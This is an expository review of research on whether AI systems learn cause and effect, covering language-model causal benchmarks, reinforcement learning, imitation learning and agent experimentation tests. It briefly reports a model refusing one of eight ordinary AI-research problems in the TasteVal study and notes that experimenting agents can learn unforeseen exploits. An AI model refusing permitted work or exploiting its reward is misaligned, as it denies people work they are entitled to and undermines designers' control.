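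A failure also shows only that the system does not apply the right model in that situation. The knowledge may be present but unused, as in bird-image classifiers where retraining the final layer can recover the relevant features. The edits to Othello-GPT and the fine-tuning tests of Vafa and colleagues can distinguish unused knowledge from missing knowledge, at least in small networks where researchers know the correct model. These methods are harder to use when nobody knows the correct model, because a probe needs labels and the inductive-bias test needs a list of states.

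Many uses do not require a complete causal model. In the pneumonia project, a system only needed to predict correctly what would happen if hospitals sent certain patients home, and it could do that without representing much else about the disease.

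## What language models learn about cause and effect from text

A language model that learns by predicting text never acts on the things the text describes, and observation alone is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. But people write about the experiments they have run, how things work, and what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. A model can therefore learn their causal findings without intervening in anything itself.

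### Experiments that someone has already written up

In the invented drug example, 74% of the people who took the drug survived, but only 25% would survive if everyone took it. No program could learn the second figure from the patients' records alone. But a language model might train on a report that doctors gave the drug to a random sample of patients and 25% survived. Predicting that number requires the result of an intervention. The model's loss on the token "25" is 4.6 if it gives that token a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if it gives it a probability of 90%.

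In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Chang (2026) claims that this kind of training provides no signal for distinguishing P(Y | X) from P(Y | do(X)). That is true of training on plain records but seems too strong for text. Training rewards "74" after a description of hospital records and "25" after a description of a trial, so a model can only do well on both if it distinguishes the two contexts. It could do that without understanding why the figures differ.

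Text also contains many accounts of what somebody knew, what they decided to do and how it turned out. A commenter in *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model can learn causal reasoning by imitating such accounts, even if it takes no actions during training.

Text is an uneven sample of how events are related, though. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveys tests in which OpenAI's earlier GPT models often reported causal links where there were none, possibly because writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely mention that two events were unrelated. Models from the Chinese Qwen family tend to make the opposite mistake. They often name no cause even when the text contains enough evidence, perhaps because later stages of training made them cautious.

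### From "curve fitting" to "causal parrots"

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie placed the machine learning of 2018 on the association level of Pearl's ladder of causation, and Pearl has dismissed it as "curve fitting". He partly changed his mind in an interview with Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), because he had not considered that training data might contain causal information. He said the ladder's restrictions no longer hold for language models because "text may contain information on levels two and three".

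Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a story from the book in which a captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and a prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered correctly that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl still maintained that it had no causal model. He predicted that a user would have to start prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

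In 2023, Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig, Devendra Singh Dhami and Kristian Kersting called language models "causal parrots", which gave the sceptical view its name. They note that ordinary sentences can state causal facts, such as the effect of altitude on temperature. A model that learns which words go together will then repeat the fact correctly. In their view, it has learned a correlation between words that happens to describe a cause. If so, the model should fail when its training text doesn't contain the answer.

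Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from Pearl's work. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) relies on his views to argue that language models cannot learn causal relations. In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, Wu and Yu argue that models such as GPT-4 have refuted his criticism of AI, but that his causal theory remains valuable.

Causal knowledge can be useful even if a model only repeats it. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced correct causal arguments more often than the best earlier methods. Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI* reports a success rate of about 97% for basic tasks and 86% for harder ones about particular events. In the best-known basic task, the model receives only the names of two variables, such as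 altitude and temperature, and has to identify which affects the other.

Language models' causal knowledge is mostly recall, but it supplies what observational data lack. A causal discovery algorithm often can't tell which of two variables influences the other, whereas a model trained on medical texts can suggest that a patient's condition normally influences the choice of treatment. Kıcıman reports that such help has halved the time it takes to design a good analysis, with people checking the result. They need to check because some causal facts are specific to one setting. If a hospital recorded severity a week after treatment, adjusting for it would be a mistake, but a model couldn't learn from a textbook when that hospital recorded it.

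Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further and argues that training itself uncovers causal structure. He compares it to the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill and others described. If two situations differ in only one circumstance and the outcome changes, that circumstance made the difference. Consider the sentence "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it". Replacing "the stone floor" with "a cushion" makes "broke" a much less likely next word, but replacing "she" with "he" hardly matters. Training on huge amounts of varied text adjusts a model's parameters to reflect which words make a difference. Pietsch sees a fundamental parallel with experiments, in which scientists vary one circumstance at a time.

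The parallel has a weak point, however. If someone in a story picks up an umbrella instead of sunglasses, "rain" becomes a more likely word later on, although umbrellas don't cause rain. The umbrella makes a difference to the text because the writer chose it to suit the weather. An experimenter avoids this problem by setting the circumstance independently of everything else, but nobody does that to the sentences in a training corpus. Pietsch says the match between text and world depends on a suitable choice of training texts. His account explains how a model can learn causes that writers have described correctly, but it gives less reason to expect the model to find causes that writers have missed.

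### Recalling causes and working them out

A model can recall that smoking causes cancer because thousands of documents contain the fact. But it has to use the numbers or rules it is given to work out whether one unfamiliar variable affects another. The testable definition of causal understanding includes interventions absent from training, so recall alone does not satisfy it.

Early tests of this second ability are now mainly of historical interest. Corr2Cause gave models a list of correlations between lettered variables and asked whether a causal claim followed, and models in 2023 did little better than guessing. CLadder, from the same year, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions generated from structural causal models, covering all three levels of Pearl's ladder. GPT-4 got 62% of them right. Many of the questions use everyday variables such as smoking and cancer, so it is hard to tell whether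 a right answer came from the numbers in the question or from memory.

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, tried to separate the two by replacing the variables' names with placeholders such as X₁. One of the original questions contains these figures:

| | Not assigned the drug | Assigned the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low cholesterol | 71% | 76% |
| Has a sister | 48% | 8% |

The question is whether having a sister makes low cholesterol more likely. The story is deliberately absurd, and the assignment of the drug serves as an instrumental variable, which affects cholesterol only through having a sister. The effect is therefore

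(76% − 71%) / (8% − 48%) = −0.125.

Having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 percentage points, so the answer is no. Anyone who ignores the figures and remembers that sisters have nothing to do with cholesterol will also answer no. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024, answered "no" with 99% confidence before the replacement and "yes" with 55% confidence after it.

Yu and Zhou tested five small models and nine larger ones, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. Besides CLadder, they used CRASS, a set of multiple-choice counterfactual questions, and e-CARE, which tests common-sense knowledge of causes. The figures are average accuracies. The small models' averages for CRASS and e-CARE exclude one model that gave the same answer to every question.

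| Questions | Guessing | Small models: original / placeholders | Larger models: original / placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, interventions only | 50% | 61.8% / 54.2% | 64.2% / 57.5% |
| CRASS | 25% | 74.8% / 47.8% | 91.6% / 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 50% | 68.3% / 57.2% | 81.1% / 63.0% |

The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are weak evidence because the program replaced every noun in their questions. If a question about a man swallowing poison becomes one about X₁ swallowing X₂, nobody can say what would happen to X₁. The drops show that these questions require knowledge of the world, as their designers intended.

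The drop on CLadder is more informative, because the questions still contained the figures needed to answer them. Clumsy editing may explain some of the drop. In the cholesterol question, the program replaced "having" but not "sister", so the model had to interpret "X₃ a sister". Yu and Zhou doubt that grammar was the main cause, because the small models' accuracy fell most on topics where memory should help. It fell 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on questions about smoking, but rose 9 on questions about water. Yu and Zhou also point out that accuracy on CLadder's purely observational questions did not fall. This is less convincing, because the small models got only 51% of those right to begin with, which left little room for a fall.

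The models also had to answer with a single word, without writing out a calculation. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Given five solved examples, Qwen2.5-14B got 72% of the placeholder questions right, compared with 64% on the original wording without examples. The model therefore already had at least part of the ability but did not use it without examples. The study did not include the leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and all three companies have since released stronger ones.

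Akiba's *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot test with a similar design. One language model received the same numerical evidence twice, once with meaningful variable names and once with codes. It reliably chose the correct causal structure when the names were meaningful, but with codes it often chose the wrong one or gave unstable answers, most clearly when it had to disregard a misleading overall correlation. A pilot on a single model can't show how common the problem is, but the result agrees with the drop on CLadder.

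Meaningful names might help a model interpret the numbers, or they might lead it to ignore them. A tester can check by using a name that contradicts the data. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, simulated data about a drink and people's health, and called the drink either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and data. Each model was right in two of the four cases, a score it could have got without seeing the data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced these models with stronger ones.

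Yamin, Gupta and colleagues also found that, when reading stories, leading models of the time often treated an earlier event as the cause of a later one, or relied on facts learned in training instead of the story. Simple changes to how the researchers posed the task made the reasoning more robust, which again suggests that the models had an ability they did not always use.

Some evidence does not fit the idea that language models only recall memorised answers. Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared people with four language models on problems in which two causes share an effect, such as rain and a sprinkler that can both wet a pavement. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers, but GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude often came closer to the correct probabilities than people did. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models' uncertainty on causal tasks depended on how complex the task was,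 not on how familiar the data were. If the models had mainly been recalling answers, familiar data should have made them more certain.

### Teaching a model an invented world

Renaming variables does not show what a model has already learned about similar problems. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, addresses this by controlling the causal facts. The researchers generate a world with a known causal diagram and simple true-or-false rules, and write out examples of what happens in it. They fine-tune language models on these examples, then test them on simple predictions and on questions about association and interventions.

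The models learned individual mechanisms. They also handled a shifted distribution if their training data included some examples from it. They had trouble with new causal chains, new structures and transferring knowledge between kinds of task. For example, a model might learn that A switches on B and that B switches on C, but fail to work out how setting A would affect C. The researchers conclude that the models had learned local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole.

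This result resembles KataGo's partial protection against ring attacks, which covered mainly the kinds of ring it had already encountered. It may also explain why other studies reach different conclusions. A model trained on a very large and varied collection of text will have seen something close to most test questions, so it can do well without being able to handle an unfamiliar structure. However, fine-tuning on one artificial world provides much less experience than a model's main training, so the study may understate what the model learns from that training.

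### Questions that come with a dataset

Analysts usually have data and a question, but no warning about the pitfalls in the data. Du and colleagues designed their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, around this situation. It has 15 challenges, each with five questions and five simulated datasets of more than 500 cases. One challenge is Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation reverses within every subgroup, as when a treatment looks harmful until the analyst adjusts for severity.

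The questions range from very easy to very hard. In the very easy version of the Simpson's paradox question, the model is told which variable is the confounder and that it should adjust for it. In the very hard version, it is told only that someone wants to know whether the treatment affects the outcome. In one condition, the models read the raw data and answered directly. In the other, they wrote a program to analyse the data and then interpreted its output.

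GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100% against a detailed list of requirements. Three doctoral students in statistics regraded 150 of them, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the available points. These are the results for six of the ten models:

| Model | Answering directly | Using code | Using code, very easy | Using code, very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7% | 43.0% | 56.7% | 32.8% |
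| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 37.3% | 57.8% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek (chat version) | 32.4% | 36.1% | 55.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4% | 31.8% | 46.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 29.4% | 39.7% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.4% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 2.7% |

Code helped the stronger models because they no longer had to estimate averages from hundreds of rows of numbers. On questions about confounding, o4-mini's score rose from 41% to 62%. The weakest models did worse with code because their programs often failed to run. No model scored above 19% on counterfactual questions, with or without code.

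The most useful result is the gap between the very easy and very hard questions. GPT-4.1 could often adjust for a confounder when the question named it, but did much worse when it had to notice the confounder itself. This matters because the people who most need help with an analysis are unlikely to know which confounder to mention. The grading was strict, however, since an answer on Simpson's paradox earned full marks only if it explained why the overall comparison was misleading.

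Du and colleagues also gave models real data on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the data showed a bias towards men. Every model got it wrong. Some attributed the raw difference in success rates to gender, and others explained it by Simpson's paradox. The researchers' analysis supported neither explanation, and once they corrected for the number of comparisons, they found no statistical evidence of bias within any discipline.

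The newest models in the benchmark, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from April 2025. Today's leading models are much better at writing and correcting code, so they would probably score far higher. They would still have to decide what to adjust for, which depends on how the data came about.

### Open-ended what-if questions

Most of these tests have a right answer that a program can compute. A question such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" has no single right answer, though some answers explain the consequences better than others. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 such questions from websites, including Quora and a forum for writers of alternate history, into a benchmark called WhatIfBench and tested six leading models of the time on it.

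Another language model, GPT-5.4, grades the answers in two ways. For the process score, it breaks an answer into claims, draws an arrow wherever the answer presents one claim as a cause or condition of another, and checks each arrow against the text. The score is the share of arrows that pass. For the rubric score, it rates the answer from 1 to 10 on requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

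| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94% | 63.31% | 64.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39% | 54.82% | 59.11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.43% | 52.24% | 56.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78% | 54.50% | 55.12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07% | 46.45% | 52.26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07% | 49.92% | 51.99% |

The process score measures whether an answer clearly states its causal links, not whether they are true. For example, an answer might say that the tides would be stronger without the Moon because nothing would hold the water back. This is wrong, since the Moon causes most of the tides, but the answer should pass because the link is explicit. The rubric score can penalise such an error only if GPT-5.4 detects it.

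The ranking of the models seems reliable. When Wang, Du and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge instead, the order stayed the same and the final scores changed by 0.63 points on average. The automatic final scores correlated at 0.83 with human graders' scores, compared with 0.94 between human graders.

The level of the scores is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5's final score of 64.62% does not mean that a third of its causal reasoning was wrong, because the judge has instructions to reject a link by default and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. In three human audits, 8% to 11% of the arrows GPT-5.4 drew were faulty, so an answer can also lose marks for a link it never contained. The researchers give no scores for answers written by human experts for comparison.

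The benchmark may also measure general ability as much as counterfactual reasoning. Its ranking of the six models is almost the same as that of a general index of model quality, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The same models scored between 90% and 93% on one other counterfactual benchmark with fixed answers and between 77% and 86% on another, in quite different orders.

Among answers with a final score below 60, unsupported or missing causal steps were the most common fault for every model, affecting 49% to 70% of these answers. GPT-5.5's weak answers departed from the premise 14.5% of the time, compared with 30% to 39% for the other models. Models can evidently lose track of an imagined world and reason about the real one instead. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer and stronger than any of the six models tested, so 64.62% is not the current limit.

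### Practising on simulators

If language models reason poorly about unfamiliar causal systems, more practice might help, and simulators can supply the correct answers. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, describe how they build the simulators behind the training results mentioned earlier:

1. A language model writes a structural causal model as a short Python program and adds one variable at a time.
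2. After each addition, automatic checks confirm that the program still runs and that its causal structure is consistent.
3. The program generates questions about its own variables and computes the answers.
4. The language model in training receives the causal model, as code or as ordinary text, together with a question. It earns a reward if its answer is correct.

To answer a counterfactual question, the model has to infer the background factors from what actually happened, change one variable, and recompute everything that depends on it. It has to give the value of every variable in the system, so it can't earn the reward by guessing a single yes or no.

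Adding variables one at a time helps with larger systems. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, had to turn a standard scale of stroke severity into a program, it succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it added variables one at a time and in 20 of 100 when it wrote the whole program at once.

The gains from this training carried over to medical examples and to other researchers' problems. They were larger with more training and when difficulty increased gradually. A model could improve by training on simulators it had written itself, and trained models outperformed larger, untrained models of the same family. Astorga and colleagues used GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B to build the simulators, and stronger models now exist.

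This looks more encouraging than the study with invented worlds, where the models struggled with new structures, but the tasks are different. Models in that study had to work out the rules from examples and then combine them, while a model trained on simulators receives the rules with each question.

Language models' results in mathematics are strong evidence that they do more than repeat what they have read. Astorga and colleagues note that the models have surpassed human performance in the subject but still struggle with causal reasoning. A model that proves a new theorem cannot have recalled the proof from a text, and low scores from models that had to answer in one word are a poor guide to what today's systems can work out. But a proof needs no information beyond its stated axioms, whereas someone asking why two variables agree 80% of the time is missing information that reasoning cannot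 supply, and often has to run an experiment to get it.

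## Learning causes by acting and experimenting

An experiment provides information about causes because the experimenter sets one of the variables, so its usual causes no longer affect it. A system that learns by trial and error constantly does this with its own actions, but one that learns by copying only observes actions somebody else chose, and it can mistake the effect of an action for the reason behind it.

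### Why an agent's own actions are informative

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses the example of a hockey player deciding whether to shoot. Injury makes her less likely to shoot and less likely to score when she does, so her health is a confounder. Suppose she is injured in half her games and gets the same number of chances in every game. When healthy, she shoots at 80% of her chances and scores with 30% of her shots. When injured, she shoots at 20% of her chances and scores with 10% of her shots.

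A coach who doesn't know about the injuries will find that 26% of the player's shots go in, because four in five of them come from games in which she is healthy. If she tossed a coin at every chance to decide whether to shoot, half of her shots would come from games in which she was injured, and only 20% would go in. That is also the share that would go in if she shot at every chance. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a random choice removes the link between the action and every confounder, known or unknown, so the coin gives the correct figure even if nobody has thought of injuries.

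A reinforcement-learning agent does much the same when it explores. Some of its actions are random, so no hidden factor can influence both these actions and the reward. Its other actions depend only on what it has observed, and it can take those observations into account. The player knows whether she is injured, so she can keep separate figures for the two cases. Schulte and Poupart prove that if the learner has the same observations as whoever chose the actions, then

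P(reward | action, observations) = P(reward | do(action), observations).

An agent that experiments can learn the effects of its actions from plain averages, without a causal diagram. It learns how its actions affect the reward it actually receives, so it can also learn exploits its designers did not foresee.

Learning from another agent's records is riskier, because that agent may have reacted to something the learner cannot see. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a standard type of environment with hidden confounders, no amount of such records can determine what the actions do. In one example with two states and two actions, the best policy calculated from the records is the exact reverse of the policy that works best. The learner cannot detect this error from the records, because they satisfy the usual mathematical assumptions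 as well as experimental data would.

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared agents that could intervene on variables with agents that could only observe them. Overall, the agents that could intervene did only slightly better (p = 0.06). Their advantage was clear when hidden common causes affected the variable in question (p = 0.00001). They also did better than agents that intervened at random, so they had learned to choose informative interventions.

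### What an agent's own experience can miss

Randomising an action measures its average effect, which can hide important differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a casino with two slot machines. Two hidden factors influence both which machine a player is drawn to and how likely each machine is to pay out. When players choose for themselves, each machine pays out 15% of the time. When an experimenter assigns the machines at random, each pays out 30% of the time, so the choice of machine seems not to matter.

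It does matter, however. If half of the players are drawn to each machine, the 30% is an average of two equal groups. Players who get the machine they were drawn to still win 15% of the time, so the others must win 45%, and everyone should play the machine they are not drawn to. An agent can discover this only if it records what it was inclined to do before doing something else. The example also shows a limit of Schulte and Poupart's argument, which assumes that an agent knows the causes of its own actions. This is reasonable for software that stores its inputs, but a casino player may not know what draws her to a machine.

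Schulte and Poupart themselves point out another limit. The hockey player can use her averages to answer "What if I had shot instead of passing?" But even if she has learned entirely from her own actions, she needs a causal model to answer "I passed and we failed to score. What if I had shot?" The model lets her take into account what the failure suggests about that moment, perhaps that the goalkeeper was playing unusually well.

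An agent also varies only its actions, not everything it sees. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) considers an agent that collects pills in a simple world with grass and sand. The agent may be looking for the pill, or it may be following the floor type, which has always matched the pill's location. If the agent cannot change the floor, exploring does not separate the effect of the floor from that of the pill. An analyst cannot tell which one the agent is following by watching it succeed, so the researchers had to vary the floor and the pill independently and record where the agent went.

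### A driver who brakes because the brake light is on

In imitation learning, a network learns to predict what an expert would do in each situation, then acts on its predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how this can fail, using the example of two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One network's input shows only the road, while the other's also includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's behaviour very well. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so nothing triggers it to start braking.

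De Haan and colleagues call this problem causal confusion. Its unusual symptom is that more information makes the driving worse. Testing on further recordings will not reveal the problem, because the human is still driving in them. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Networks that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better, but when they drove, their average distance was about half that of the other networks, and they had nearly twice as many collisions.

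The researchers reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the input in five tasks, including three Atari games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves and worse at playing. Their correction works like this:

1. Train one network to copy the expert while hiding a random selection of its inputs, and tell it which ones are hidden. It then has a policy for every possible set of inputs.
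2. Choose a set of inputs, let the network act using only those, and record its total reward.
3. Estimate how much each input helps or harms the reward, and choose helpful inputs more often in the next attempt.
4. After enough attempts, keep the best set.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible sets, so the method estimates a separate weight for each input instead of trying every set. In a second version, the network still acts using different sets of inputs, but the researchers judge the sets by the expert's advice instead of the reward. They ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most from set to set.

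In two simple control tasks, judging the sets by reward removed most of the damage within tens of attempts. In two of the three Atari games, the corrected network played as well as one that had never seen the misleading number. Asking the expert helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. The method needs inputs that each represent one thing, so for the games another network first had to compress the image into 30 or 50 numbers. In all these tests, the researchers had planted the misleading input.

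Later work found similar problems in more realistic systems. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on imitators that repeat the previous action. Because this source of error is known in advance, the paper's method needs no practice in the environment. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard, with examples such as driving networks that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that act on the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Each case has needed either its own remedy or the general but laborious one of repeatedly asking an expert during training.

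Some researchers deny that the problem is causal and attribute it to distribution shift, meaning that the imitator ends up in situations the expert never met. The two explanations seem compatible. The brake light stops being useful because the network's own actions now determine when it comes on, which is both a causal change and a distribution shift.

### Learning to experiment by watching experiments

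Imitation can also teach a system how to find causes for itself. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to copy an expert in small artificial worlds. Each world had five variables and a new causal diagram. The expert first intervened on every variable to see what it affected, then used the results to make a particular variable as large as possible. The network never acted during training.

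In the training worlds, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the test worlds, D was the strongest influence on E. The network intervened on each variable, as the expert had done, found the new link and used it to get nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value. It had to intervene during the test, because observation alone was not enough. In another version with ten variables, it intervened only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when the combination was new.

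This network could have developed the same causal confusion as the driving networks. It probably avoided this confusion because the causal diagram changed every time, so no variable stayed a reliable shortcut, and because the expert's later decisions depended on experimental results that the network could also see.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to change an object and check the result to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. The model could handle cases where the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

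Explanations also helped when the data alone could not show which feature mattered. In one set of training worlds, the rewarded object was unusual in colour, shape and texture at once. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned either shape or texture. When the three unusual features later no longer occurred together in one object, these networks chose objects by the feature their explanations had mentioned.

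These results are evidence against the view that passively trained models can only repeat causal facts. But they come from small worlds with few possible experiments, and the networks could copy expert experimenters. Lampinen and colleagues still expect systems that also learn from their own actions to develop more robust strategies.

### Fifteen experiments to repair a hidden system

Today's language-model agents can request data, run experiments and write code to analyse the results. The benchmark *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests how well these agents investigate a system whose causal structure they do not know. In its main part, the output of a greenhouse, data centre, hospital ward or similar system has dropped, and the agent has to find out why and recommend a fix. A hidden structural causal model computes the result of every experiment.

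The agent can read 26 signals and change about 25 controls. In one greenhouse, the plants get water about 12 times a day when 25.6 times would be best. This causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with the yield only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Correcting the watering raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. The names and units are realistic, but each control's causal role is random, so knowledge of real greenhouses helps little.

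The agent has 15 experiments. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a new batch of 400. At each turn it sees only the latest result and its own notes, but it can analyse earlier data with code.

Each world has one of nine causal structures, designed so that a fix chosen from correlations without a test will usually fail. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which each of three models recommended a working fix. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from 540 worlds, and those for the other two are averages of three runs on 54 worlds.

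| Structure | What misleads someone who relies on correlations | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A confounded variable looks like the cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| Selection | The records leave out some cases | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one setting reaches it | 65 | 83 | 61 |
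| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | Both too little and too much of the remedy fail | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Competing causes | Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms the other | 0 | 6 | 0 |

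A score of 6% here means one success in 18 attempts. The hidden-subtype worlds are especially hard because they also contain a second cause. Claude Opus 5.5 found the right policy for the subgroups three times, but each time it left out the fix for the other cause.

#### How the benchmark scores an answer

The simulator applies the recommended fix and calculates how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

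(outcome with the fix − outcome with no change) / (best possible outcome − outcome with no change)

A fix works if this is at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, the fix would have to raise the yield to about 1,005 grams. The agent must also explain the hidden cause by naming a signal that tracks it, listing the misleading correlations, and giving the direction in which each relevant control acts. The benchmark accepts an answer only if the fix works and the explanation scores at least 0.8.

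GPT-6 Astra met both conditions in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with public weights stayed below 4%. Single runs are unreliable, since GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs on the same worlds gave 43%, 22% and 31%.

#### Where the investigations stopped

Chen and colleagues could also check whether each experiment an agent ran would have counted as a working fix. The figures are percentages of worlds in each model's first run.

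| Model | Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | Also tested it in the right direction | Tried a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

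The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a relevant control but often missed the right dose or a second control they also needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test a relevant control by itself. When agents had tried a working fix, they recommended one in 95% of cases, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

A simple program did almost as well as the best agent at finding fixes. It takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose. This fixed 51% of the worlds, compared with an average of 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Choosing controls and doses at random fixed 13%. A correlation can therefore be a useful guide to what to test, even in worlds where acting on it untested would be a mistake. But the program never solved a world with competing causes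 or hidden subtypes, and it was poor at explaining causes.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because the program kept all its data in memory while the agents could not see their whole history. Giving them the whole history raised GPT-6 Astra's fix rate from 50% to 65% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 39% to 52%, but barely changed GPT-6.1 Sol's. Doubling the number of experiments to 30 raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that met both conditions from 17% to 30%.

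Agents do far better when the question already specifies what to compare. In another part of the benchmark, they answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether one named variable affects another, and can request observations or interventions first. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% in at least one set-up, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100% but almost never repaired a failing system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored between 62% and 94% depending on the set-up. Using the right evidence and deciding which evidence to collect therefore seem to be fairly separate skills.

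### Experiments in AI research

A test of real research skills gave more favourable results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 language models with 24 experts on eight problems from AI research. The problems are secret, but in a discarded example the task was to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages.

The model or expert only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model and expert, writes and runs the programs. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. At least two experts tried each problem, and the researchers compared the models with the best of them. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient.

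Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight problems, but this hardly affected the result. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. It often combined several training runs in one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

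None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented method. Most of the better ones combined published techniques. The experts' submissions contained no new methods either, so the models and the experts didn't differ in this respect.

### Why the two tests give such different pictures

Claude Opus 5.5 took both tests, so the difference must come mainly from the tests. TasteVal compares models with people, while ACED compares them with the best possible fix and gives no human scores. Experts might also repair fewer than half of the ACED systems within 15 experiments.

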